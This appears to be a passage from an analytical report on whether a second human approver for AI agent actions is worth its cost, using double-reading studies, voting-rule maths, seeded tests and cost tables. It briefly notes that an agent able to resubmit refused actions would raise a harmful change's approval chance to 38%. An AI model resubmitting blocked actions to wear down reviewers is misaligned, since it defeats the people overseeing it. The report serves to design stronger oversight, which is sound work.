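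One way agents change the reviewer's job is by increasing the number of changes to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an analysis in which organisations using a Cursor coding agent merged 26% more changes than those that did not. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less of their time, and requiring two reviewers per change doubles the number of reviews needed.

The timing of oversight has also changed. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their oversight before the final review, by restricting what the agent could do, planning the task with it and watching it work. A second reviewer who sees only the finished code change has missed all of this. That reviewer may notice an assumption that the first developer and the agent both made, but may also lack the knowledge to question it. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many faults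 a second reviewer finds, so their interviews can't show which is more common.

### How much of the expected gain arrived

The table puts the studies with usable counts on one scale. Its fourth column shows what two people would have caught if their errors had been independent and neither had reduced their effort. The last column shows how much of that improvement over one person the pairs actually achieved.

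| Study | One person | Two people | Two people, expected | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses in simulations (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues) | 66% | 78% | 89% | 51% |
| Dutch mammograms (Coolen and colleagues) | 71% | 81% | 92% | 46% |
| Norwegian mammograms (*Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*) | 65% | 76% | 88% | 50% |
| Proofreading together (Nihei and colleagues) | 32% | 50% | 53% | 84% |

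The first three results are very close, and the Berlin control-room pairs also achieved about half of their expected gain in coverage. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the losses had different causes. The nurses lost some of their gain to reduced effort, while most of the radiologists' loss probably came from hard cases. The proofreaders did better, but they had extra time and talked throughout.

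How common the errors were seems to matter less than one might expect. The nurses had more than one planted error for every two doses, while fewer than one in a hundred of the Dutch women had cancer, yet the second person provided a similar share of the expected gain in both cases. Radiologists may cope with rarity because reading mammograms is a large part of their job. Each Dutch radiologist read at least 10,000 a year, and tests soon showed whether a recalled woman had cancer. An engineer who approves a few agent actions between other tasks lacks both that practice and that feedback.

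Independence seems to matter more. In the three studies where double review achieved about half of the expected gain, the reviewers judged separately. In the children's hospital, where nurses nearly always shared information during the check, double-checking had no measurable benefit. An approval tool that shows two people the same summary, and shows the second person the first approval, is closer to the hospital's checks than to the Dutch screening programme. Half of the expected gain is therefore a reasonable first guess for approvers who each examine the evidence themselves, but is probably too high for those who don't.

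## How many votes should be needed to block an action

When a company requires two approvals, either approver can block an action alone. The company could instead block an action only if most of its reviewers object, ask a third person to settle disagreements, or have reviewers score how suspicious the action seems and block it if the average is too high. The choice of rule can greatly change how many harmful actions the same reviewers catch and how many harmless ones they block.

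### What each rule catches

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a paper on how organisations choose projects, give the arithmetic for independent errors. Suppose each of n reviewers objects with probability p, and k objections are enough to block. The probability of a block is then the sum, for every j from k to n, of

[n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

If three approvers vote independently and each votes to block with probability p, a majority blocks the action with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. When each approver catches 70% of the actions that should be blocked, the group catches 78.4% of them. When each wrongly votes to block 5% of acceptable actions, the group blocks 0.7% of them.

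The table applies each rule to the shop's 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless changes. The columns for overlapping errors use the shared-noise model with ρ = 0.61, as before. The rows for average scores assume the company sets the criterion so that the group blocks 5% of harmless changes.

| Reviewers and rule | Caught, independent | False blocks, independent | Caught, overlapping | False blocks, overlapping |
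|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Two, either can block | 91 | 98 | 83 | 84 |
| Two, both must object | 49 | 2.5 | 57 | 16 |
| Two, average score | 92 | 50 | 78 | 50 |
| Three, any one can block | 97 | 143 | 88 | 110 |
| Three, majority decides | 78 | 7 | 72 | 32 |
| Three, average score | 98 | 50 | 81 | 50 |

Letting any one reviewer block an action catches more bad actions but also blocks more good ones, because each added reviewer may object, rightly or wrongly. The same pattern appears in the 106,093 Dutch breast screenings that Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*. One radiologist alone would have referred 1.24% of the women for more tests and caught 63.9% of the cancers. If two radiologists and a pair of radiographers (the staff who take the images) had read each mammogram, and any objection had led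 to a referral, they would have referred 2.04% of the women and caught 76.9% of the cancers.

Overlap makes this rule's false blocks less of a problem, as it did for the radiologists in the study by Coolen and colleagues. In the table, overlap lowers the number of false blocks from 98 to 84 for two reviewers and from 143 to 110 for three.

Majority voting removes errors that only one reviewer makes. When reviewers' errors overlap, its false blocks rise from 7 to 32 and it catches fewer harmful changes. Even with independent errors, a majority of three catches only eight more harmful changes than one reviewer, so its main benefit is fewer false blocks.

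A majority vote can also overrule the only reviewer with the relevant knowledge. If only the colleague from the refunds team objects to the database deletion, the deletion goes ahead. In the earlier example with 90 easy and 10 hard actions, a reviewer working alone catches 10% of the hard ones. Three reviewers catch about 3% if a majority is needed to block an action, and 27% if any one of them can block it.

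*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall and colleagues, 2019) gives a general condition for avoiding this. As a group with independent errors grows, it becomes almost always right only if the share of votes needed to block lies between one member's false-block rate and catch rate. For the shop as a whole, that range is 5% to 70%, so a majority qualifies, but for the hard actions the share must be below 10%.

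### Which disputed actions should go ahead

With two reviewers, the voting rule matters only when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz show that the right rule depends on whether the disputed actions, taken together, are worth allowing. If the shop's reviewers err independently, they disagree about 42 harmful and 95 harmless changes. Letting either reviewer block a change is then worthwhile if allowing one harmful change does more damage than blocking about 2.3 harmless ones. If their errors overlap, they disagree about 25 harmful and 68 harmless changes, and the threshold rises to about 2.7.

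The threshold depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. If the queue had 10 harmful changes for every 1,000 harmless ones, the threshold for independent reviewers would be about 23. The harm from a deleted customer database would easily exceed this, but the harm from a badly worded internal message might not. If a company prefers to let disputed actions through, adding a second reviewer won't catch any more harmful actions. The second reviewer can help only by approving harmless actions that the first refused.

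### What a yes-or-no vote throws away

Some rules in the first table block more changes than others, so the table doesn't show which rule makes the best use of the reviewers' judgement. The comparison is fairer if the reviewers adjust their criteria under each rule until the group blocks 5% of harmless changes. The next table shows the results for three reviewers. One reviewer alone catches 70% of harmful changes.

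| Rule for three reviewers | Harmful changes caught, independent | Harmful changes caught, overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 89% | 77% |
| Majority decides | 94% | 79% |
| All three must object | 90% | 77% |
| Average score | 98% | 81% |

Averaging the reviewers' scores works best because it takes into account how strongly each one suspects the action. But when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the best rule catches only about four more bad actions per hundred than the worst, so making their errors more independent would help much more than changing the rule.

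The voting rule matters more in larger groups. Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, used signal detection theory to compare rules for groups that vote on whether a noisy display contains a signal. When members judge independently, a group's d′ grows with the number of members raised to a power that depends on the rule, a result Sorkin, Hays and West restated in their 2001 paper on the gauge experiment.

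| Rule | Power | d′ of nine members, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal pooling | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Simple majority | 0.43 | 2.6 |
| All but one must agree | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Unanimous | 0.16 | 1.4 |

By this estimate, nine people who must be unanimous are about as sensitive as two people with ideally pooled judgments. The powers are only rough guides, since the loss also depends on where members set their criteria. In the three-reviewer example, requiring all three to object raises d′ by 36%, whereas a power of 0.16 implies 19%.

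Sorkin, West and Robinson also tested groups of five and seven people. As the model predicted, simple majorities performed best and unanimous votes worst.

Real reviewers gain less from voting than independent ones would, because their errors overlap. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) randomly combined 101 radiologists' separate readings of 182 mammograms into simulated groups. A single radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and recalled 33.6% of healthy women. With a well-chosen voting threshold, groups of five caught 86.1% at a similar false-alarm rate. This raised d′ by about a third, from about 1.14 to 1.51, whereas ideal pooling of five independent readers would have more than doubled it. Beyond nine readers, adding another made little difference.

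Average scores have practical problems that the model leaves out. Two equally worried reviewers may score the same action 6 and 3 out of 10, so a company would need to compare each reviewer's scores with what later happened. An average can also hide a well-founded objection. If the colleague from the refunds team gives the deletion a 10 and two database engineers give it a 1, the average is only 4. A sensible compromise might be to let anyone block an action by naming a specific harm, and to average scores only when the doubts are vague.

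### Requiring everyone's consent

In the experiments by Sorkin, West and Robinson, a group under a unanimous rule reported a signal only if every member did. The equivalent rule in an approval queue would block an action only if every reviewer objected, which few companies would want. Requiring every reviewer to approve is also a unanimous rule, but it lets a single objection block the action.

The model gives harmful and harmless actions bell curves of the same shape, so swapping them does not change the mathematics. Requiring unanimous approval should therefore waste information much as requiring a unanimous vote to block does. But the company may still prefer unanimous approval, because it catches a larger share of harmful actions than any other voting threshold when reviewers keep their criteria fixed, and a missed harmful action may do far more damage than a false block.

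Reviewers may change their criteria if they know how many votes are needed to block an action. Some participants in the 1998 experiment became more willing to report a signal when the rule required more votes. Conversely, approvers might become more willing to approve an action if a single objection is enough to block it.

Such a shift also has a logical reason, which the political economist Timothy Feddersen explains in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote changes the result only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who believes the others have their own information may therefore vote to convict despite personal doubts. Feddersen argues that a larger jury could then be more likely to convict an innocent person. Similarly, when approval must be unanimous, an approver's objection changes the result only if everyone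 else has approved.

Suppose the shop's two approvers reason this way, their errors are independent, and the original criterion of 1.64 balanced misses and false blocks correctly for one person. Each would then raise the criterion to about 2.01 and catch 56% of harmful changes instead of 70%. The pair would catch 81% instead of 91%, and its false-block rate would fall from 9.75% to about 4.4%. Part of the second person's contribution would therefore go to reducing false blocks, even if the company added that person to catch more harm.

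Probably few approvers reason this explicitly, and neither of two people reading the same screen has much reason to think the other knows more. Still, a company that wants the extra catches should tell approvers to judge each action as if they were the only reviewer.

Adjusting the criterion can't recover the information that voting discards. If two approvers become wary enough to block actions that worry both of them slightly, they will also block actions that worry only one of them slightly, and false blocks will rise. If they become less wary, they will miss more of the actions that worry both of them slightly. The table for three reviewers already uses the best shared criterion, and voting still catches fewer harmful changes than averaging scores does.

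### Sending disagreements to a third person

A company can have two people review every action and ask a third to decide only when they disagree. If the third is as able as the others and judges separately, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of three, but the third person spends less time reviewing. That person would see 137 of the shop's 1,100 changes if errors were independent, or about 93 if they overlapped. Wolf and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for mammograms, with extra readers only when the first two disagree.

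If a third person decides whenever two reviewers disagree, false blocks fall from 98 to 7 compared with letting either reviewer block, but catches also fall from 91 to 78, assuming independent errors. A third person with better information loses fewer catches. One who recognises 90% of the disputed harmful changes brings the total to 87. If the first two reviewers' errors overlap, the total is 80, compared with 83 when either can block. No referee can catch more than the company would by letting either reviewer block, because the referee can only confirm a block or lift it.

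Breast-screening programmes often send disagreements between two readers to arbitration instead of recalling every woman whom either reader flags. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled 17 studies of double reading. Adding a second reader generally increased both the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled, but programmes with arbitration found more cancers while recalling fewer women, as the English programme did. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers 805,206 women in England, the first reader alone recalled 4.76% of women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%.

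The result depends on who makes the final decision. In the Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, the two radiologists discussed their disagreements, and either could still insist on a referral. Discussion removed only 25 of 1,473 possible referrals, while arbitration in England removed about a third. The Dutch radiologists also referred far fewer women to begin with, so they probably had fewer weak suspicions to dismiss.

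Companies should be careful about giving refused actions another chance. Sah and Stiglitz analyse organisations in which a project rejected by one group of reviewers can go to another. If the shop sends every refused change to a second pair, and errors are independent, false blocks fall from 98 to about 10, but catches fall from 91 to 83. An agent that can keep resubmitting a refused action creates the same arrangement, even if nobody planned it. A harmful change would have a 38% chance of being approved within five reviews, each by a new pair, compared with 9% after one.

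An objection can be informative even when it is overruled. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway, where radiologists discussed every mammogram that at least one of two readers found suspicious. Women the radiologists discussed but decided not to recall had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screening, compared with women whose mammograms neither reader found suspicious. An approval process could treat an overruled objection as a reason for precautions, such as archiving old order records for a few months before deleting them.

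Referral can't catch an action that both reviewers approve. Of the 911 cancers that appeared between screenings in Norway, both readers had passed 735, and only 117 were dismissed after discussion. Many of the 735 were probably not visible at the time, since reviews of earlier mammograms find visible signs of only 20–25% of such cancers. But even perfect decisions about the disputed mammograms would have left all 735 undetected. In the shop, the third person would never see the database deletion if neither of the first two reviewers knew about the refunds job.

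## Measuring the overlap and deciding whether a second approver is worth the cost

The shop's 30% miss rate and φ of 0.4 were assumptions. A company should replace them with measurements from its own approval queue before it pays for another approver. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, kept its evidence about the agents fixed and varied only the assumed success rate of human review. The achievable reliability depended more on that assumption than on the agents' ability.

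### Planting harmful actions safely

A seeded test is a known-bad action placed in the review queue to see whether a reviewer catches it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends planting invented failures, known-bad outputs and replays of near misses among the real requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that the system must stop the test action before it takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it.

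Anthropic met this condition in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than an engineer who could lose a live database.

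To measure overlap, the company must have both approvers judge every seeded action without knowing each other's verdicts. In normal work the second approver never sees what the first refused, so the company must pass seeded actions on even after the first approver blocks them. If approvers normally see each other's verdicts, the company should also run some tests that way to find out how many more seeded actions they miss because they defer to each other.

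The seeded actions should be about as hard to recognise as the real ones. If they are all as blatant as deleting the customer table, both reviewers will catch nearly all of them, and the company will learn nothing about how well they catch changes like the one that breaks the refunds job. Past incidents and near misses are the best models. The logs and other supporting evidence must also look as they would if the request were real.

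Many airports test screeners by projecting stored X-ray images of guns and bombs onto images of passengers' bags, and use the share each screener catches to decide who needs retraining. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. But screeners who examined a sample of the images judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners sometimes recognise the fakes, they would catch fewer than 88% of real weapons.

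Seeded tests can also change the behaviour they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less ready to report one, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, but planting targets makes them less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for uncommon letters among similar ones. The students found 68.0% of them normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target and gave feedback. In another experiment, the planted trials contained only one of the two target letters, and detection of the other did not improve.

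Planting bad actions in the queue as tests may make approvers better at catching real ones. But the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in a queue without tests, and higher than the rate for kinds of harm that the tests never include. Keeping planted actions to about 1% of the queue and varying them should limit both problems.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the shop plants 220 harmful actions and both reviewers judge them separately. These invented results are close to what a 30% miss rate and a φ of 0.4 would produce.

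| | Second reviewer catches | Second reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches | 126 | 28 | 154 |
| First reviewer misses | 28 | 38 | 66 |
| Total | 154 | 66 | 220 |

The second reviewer's marginal catch is the 28 actions that only the second reviewer caught, divided by 220, or 12.7%. The joint miss rate is 38 divided by 220, or 17.3%. The miss correlation uses all four cells:

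φ = (126 × 38 − 28 × 28) / √(154 × 66 × 154 × 66) = 0.39

The numerator is the product of the two cells where the reviewers agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals.

The marginal catch is the number to use when deciding whether to add this particular reviewer. φ helps explain a disappointing result and predict what a third reviewer would add, but it can mislead when the two reviewers differ greatly in ability. Anthropic ran its automated check, auto mode, on the same 1,053 commands that the testers saw. The published counts imply that both caught 137, auto mode alone caught 800, the testers alone caught 6, and both missed 110. The testers therefore caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, when they would have caught about 16 if the errors were independent. This overlap is large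 even though φ is only 0.09, which looks close to independence, because φ cannot exceed 0.14 when the testers miss 86% of commands and auto mode misses 11%.

The table can't show whether the reviewers worked less hard because they shared the job. To find out, the shop needs to plant some actions in weeks when one person reviews alone. If reviewers catch 70% of them alone and 55% when they know a colleague is also checking, the drop comes from reduced effort.

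### How many tests are enough

If the true joint miss rate is s, the number of tests needed to estimate it within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is about

1.96² × s(1 − s) / e²

For a rate of 17% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to 217, or about 220 seeded actions. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the shop adds 20 seeded actions a month to its agent's 2,000 requests, it will need 11 months to reach 220. If 0.5% of the agent's requests are harmful, waiting for 220 real harmful actions would take 22 months, and the shop might never learn about the ones that both reviewers missed.

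With the counts in the table, the marginal catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 17%, and φ from about 0.26 to 0.53. These ranges describe one pair of people, so a company with twelve approvers should spread the tests over many pairs to learn what a two-person rule would do in general.

### Why agreement on ordinary requests is little help

Reviewers agree on most everyday requests however badly they judge the harmful ones, because nearly all everyday requests are harmless. Comparing the two reviewers' decisions on everyday traffic is therefore a poor way to measure their overlap, even though it would be much easier. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Two people who each approved 97% at random would agree about 94% of the time.

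The shop's two reviewers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless actions, independently of each other. If 0.5% of actions are harmful, the reviewers agree on 90.3% of all requests when they miss harmful actions independently and 90.5% when they miss exactly the same ones. No company could distinguish these rates in practice, although the second reviewer adds 21 catches per hundred harmful actions in the first case and none in the second.

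Statisticians often replace raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but kappa can be low even when agreement is high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who assessed 60 eyes for breeding fitness and agreed on 53, or 88%. Both passed 52 of those 53, and kappa was only 0.18. When the paper rebalanced the data so that the examiners agreed on about as many failures as passes, kappa rose to 0.77 with the same 88% agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example in which kappa is negative despite high agreement. A low kappa in an approval queue may therefore mean only that harmful actions are rare.

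The company can still use everyday traffic to measure false blocks. It can count the actions that the second reviewer refused after the first approved them, and check how many were harmless.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Capture–recapture seems to offer a way to estimate joint misses without planting anything. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a later catch has marks. In a review queue, what each reviewer catches corresponds to one catch of fish. The simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, estimates the total by multiplying the numbers each reviewer caught and dividing by the number both caught.

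Suppose 100 harmful changes pass through the shop's queue and both reviewers see all of them. Each catches 70 and, with a φ of 0.4, 57.4 of their catches overlap. The estimated total is 70 × 70 / 57.4, or about 85 harmful changes. Since the pair caught 82.6, the shop would conclude that fewer than 3 escaped, when 17.4 actually did.

The method goes wrong because it assumes that the reviewers' catches are independent, which is what the company wants to find out. If an item caught by one reviewer is more likely to be caught by another, the estimate is too low, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which applies the method to deaths at work in Norway, notes that nobody can test the assumption directly. Checking for dependence between two sources takes at least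 a third, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends three or more. Even with three reviewers, there is no record of a harmful action that none of them could recognise. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the company has a problem if even that minimum suggests that many harmful actions go uncaught.

### When the gain exceeds the cost

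Forecasters use a rule to decide whether to take a precaution, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to reviewing AI answers. An answer is worth reviewing when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss it prevents. This version assumes that reviewers catch every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, and notes that the calculation may also need to include correlated errors and delay.

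For an added approver, the marginal catch accounts for both the remaining errors and the overlap. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the average loss if a harmful one goes ahead. Adding the approver pays if

p × L × marginal catch > cost of a review + (1 − p) × extra false-block rate × cost of a false block

Suppose p is 0.5%, L is $50,000, a review costs $8 (six minutes of someone whose time costs $80 an hour) and a false block costs $40. Suppose also that the second, third and fourth reviewers add 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points to the share of harmless actions blocked. These figures are invented. The marginal catches come from the beta-binomial model with a 30% miss rate and a φ of 0.4.

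| Added reviewer | Marginal catch | Loss avoided per action | Review cost | Cost of false blocks | Net gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 12.6% | $31.50 | $8.00 | $0.60 | +$22.90 |
| Third | 5.2% | $13.05 | $8.00 | $0.40 | +$4.65 |
| Fourth | 2.8% | $7.11 | $8.00 | $0.28 | −$1.17 |

The shop should add a second reviewer, might add a third and should not add a fourth. The case for the third is fragile. If the overlap comes from blind spots that everyone shares, a third reviewer adds only 2.3 catches per hundred instead of 5.2, and the shop loses almost $3 per action. Running 220 seeded tests would not settle the question, because the third reviewer must add a marginal catch of 3.4% to break even, and the tests would measure a marginal catch of 5.2% only to within about 3 points.

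The second reviewer also needs a marginal catch rate of about 3.4% to break even, so the same 220 tests are plenty for that decision, and sometimes fewer will do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, uses a standard formula for how many clean audits it takes to rule out a given error rate. By that formula, if the second reviewer catches nothing extra in about 86 seeded tests, the shop can be 95% confident that the marginal catch rate is below 3.4% and can skip the other 134.

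### How far the answer can move

In the example, one action in about 1,600 is a harmful one that only the second reviewer stops. That many second reviews, plus the false blocks they cause, cost about $13,600. If the average harmful action costs less than this break-even amount, the second reviewer isn't worth the money. The break-even amount depends on how common harmful actions are and how much the reviewers' misses overlap.

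| Share of actions that are harmful | Break-even loss, φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $41,000 | $68,000 | $102,000 | $205,000 |
| 0.5% | $8,200 | $13,600 | $20,500 | $40,900 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $3,400 | $5,100 | $10,200 |

With a loss of $50,000, the second reviewer is worth the cost at any φ below about 0.84 if 0.5% of actions are harmful. At a φ of 0.4, the reviewer is worth the cost only if at least about 0.14% of actions are harmful. Companies probably know the share of harmful actions less well than they think, so it deserves at least as much attention as φ.

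Software changes at financial firms offer a rough comparison. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, studied more than a million changes made in 2019. According to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of all the changes and 3.8% of the major ones led to an incident. The firms had already put these changes through whatever review they required, so the share of harmful proposals was presumably higher. Only 14% of the incidents affected customers, so a company that counts every minor incident in p needs a correspondingly small L.

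An average loss can also hide the fact that a few actions cause most of the damage. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful actions cost $500 and the other costs $5 million. The average is about $50,000, but almost all of it comes from a single action. The second reviewer's value then depends on catching actions of that kind, and an overall catch rate from seeded tests would be very little evidence of how often they do.

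For two equally good reviewers and a given φ, the second adds the most catches when each misses half of the harmful actions. If both were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a second reviewer with a φ of 0.4 would catch about 7 more of every hundred harmful actions and still net about $9 per action. But the pair would miss 79% of harmful actions, and improving the first reviewer would do far more good.

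Reduced effort is the most serious problem for this calculation. If it cut each person's catch rate by 25%, as in Cymek's experiments, the pair would catch 67.5% of harmful actions, while one careful person would catch 70%. Adding the second reviewer would then lose the shop about $15 per action instead of gaining it $23. A drop of only about 16% in each person's catch rate is enough to make the second reviewer unprofitable, even though the pair would still catch slightly more than one careful person.

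The shop can often do better by requiring a second approval only when the expected loss is high. Suppose that a tenth of its actions, such as production deletions and bulk payments, account for 80% of the expected loss. A second review then yields a net gain of about $243 for each of these actions and a net loss of about $1.60 for each of the others. Restricting the rule to the risky tenth would slightly raise the total gain and remove nine-tenths of the second reviews.

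*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for single reviews but also assumes that errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy in its example is to review about a fifth of actions. If the harm exceeds the review cost, the best policy is to review everything.

### Other uses of the money

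A positive net gain means that a second approver is better than doing nothing, but the shop should still compare it with other ways to spend about $8 an action.

Instead of adding a second reviewer, an organization could give the first one twice as long. Lijo uses a model of searching for hidden objects, in which the chance that a flaw is still undetected falls by a constant proportion with each minute of looking. If a reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions after six minutes, the same reviewer would miss 9% after twelve. Adding a second reviewer with completely independent errors would give the same result, but each reviewer might then rely on the other to catch problems.

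Under the model's assumptions, looking longer will eventually reveal the flaw. For the refunds job, that holds only if the reviewer spends the six extra minutes asking other teams whether they use the table. The shop can test this by giving one reviewer twelve minutes per action for half of the seeded actions, and two reviewers six minutes each per action for the rest.

A rollback, or a way to undo an action, reduces the loss from each miss rather than the number of misses. With one reviewer, the expected loss from missed actions is $75 per action (0.5% × 30% × $50,000). If moving old rows to an archive before deleting them cut the average loss to $10,000, it would save $60 per action, almost twice what the second reviewer's catches save. It would also bring the average loss below $13,600, the point at which a second reviewer becomes worth the cost.

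Rollbacks work less often than people might hope. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model's analysis of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse a payment or message it has already sent. These runs were mostly attempts to answer benchmark questions, so the proportion in a company could be quite different. But if a rollback fully repaired the damage in the same 37% of the shop's cases, it would save about $28 per action, not far short of the $31.50 saved by a second reviewer.

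Deciding in advance which actions can be undone is difficult too. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer working with AI suggestions rated 148 agent tools for reversibility. The ratings matched a draft list for only 75 of the tools. The paper does not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy, since there was no independent second rater. Even so, a company should test its rollbacks before relying on them.

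The third alternative is to give the agent fewer permissions. The shop could let it read the production database and archive rows, but not delete them. Some harmful requests would then be impossible, and reviewers would have fewer requests to read. Halving the share of harmful actions would save about $37.50 per action with one reviewer, again more than the second reviewer's catches would save. The drawback is the useful work the agent could no longer do, which is small for an agent that rarely needs to delete anything and large for one whose main job is cleaning up data.

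These measures prevent some of the same problems, so the shop can't add up their savings. It should recalculate the second reviewer's value after each change.

### Delay and reviewers' time

The $8 covers the second reviewer's time but not the delay to the action. Open-source projects give some idea of that delay. In Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, accepted changes took a median of 0.64 days to be merged when someone had requested reviewers and 0.28 days otherwise, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports medians of 0.88 and 0.30 days for nf-core, a collection of scientific data pipelines.

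The reviewers may not have caused the difference, because people tend to request reviewers for more complicated changes. In Galaxy, the two groups also overlapped so much that the paper classed the effect as negligible. But if a second approval delayed each of the shop agent's actions by 0.36 days, the difference in Galaxy, the $23 gain would disappear once an hour of waiting cost more than about $2.65.

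Delay grows faster than workload. If requests arrive at random and one reviewer averages six minutes on each, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about five minutes when the reviewer is busy 45% of the time. If a two-person rule doubles the workload without adding staff, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 54 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore counts the waiting that a review imposes on every other task as part of that review's burden. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent asking a question it could have answered itself may hold up another agent that needs a person.

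A heavier workload can also make reviewers worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. In the simulation, sending more actions for review can let more dangerous ones through. Anthropic's testers showed a similar pattern, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if they never caught the same action, two tired reviewers who each catch 5% would catch only 10% between them, which is less than one fresh reviewer would. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add staff.

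Reviewers will probably face more pressure as AI produces more changes. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises survey research finding that AI raises the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. More changes and a higher share of bad ones would make a second approval more valuable and harder to staff.

### Evidence from long approval chains

DORA, the research programme behind that survey, has also studied software changes that need approval from outside the team, usually from a senior manager or a change advisory board. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in its 2019 data, such approvals were associated with slower delivery and showed no sign of reducing the share of changes that failed. One likely reason is that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. An agent's users could respond the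 same way, by having it combine twenty deletions into one request that is harder to check.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise found no correlation between sending every change to a board and the share of changes that failed. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports that financial organisations requiring one manual approval had a median delivery score three times that of those requiring six. Fleming works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software. The score measures how well organisations deliver software, not how much harm they prevent.

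All three findings are correlations. Organisations with fragile systems may add approvals because their changes often fail, which would make the approvals look useless even if they helped. In the FCA's review, the boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), and the FCA suggested that they might be coordinating changes more than checking them. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that at some firms the board had never rejected a change. As with the FBI's verifiers, the proposals may have been very good or the check very weak, and seeded tests would have shown which.

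DORA's findings are a reason to avoid slow, distant approvers, such as a board of managers that meets every two weeks. They don't show that a second knowledgeable colleague who reads one request for six minutes would catch nothing. DORA recommends replacing such boards with peer review, supported by automated tests.

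## Arranging two human reviews so that their errors differ

A company that adds a second approver can keep one reviewer from influencing the other by hiding the first verdict and recording both judgments before any discussion. This takes little effort. Choosing reviewers with different expertise, or giving them different evidence or questions, takes more work, but it addresses the bigger problem that the same actions tend to be hard for both reviewers.

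### Hide the first verdict

A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved an action has good reason to be less suspicious of it. In the signal detection model, this lower suspicion raised the number of harmful changes that the pair missed from 9 to 15 in every 100.

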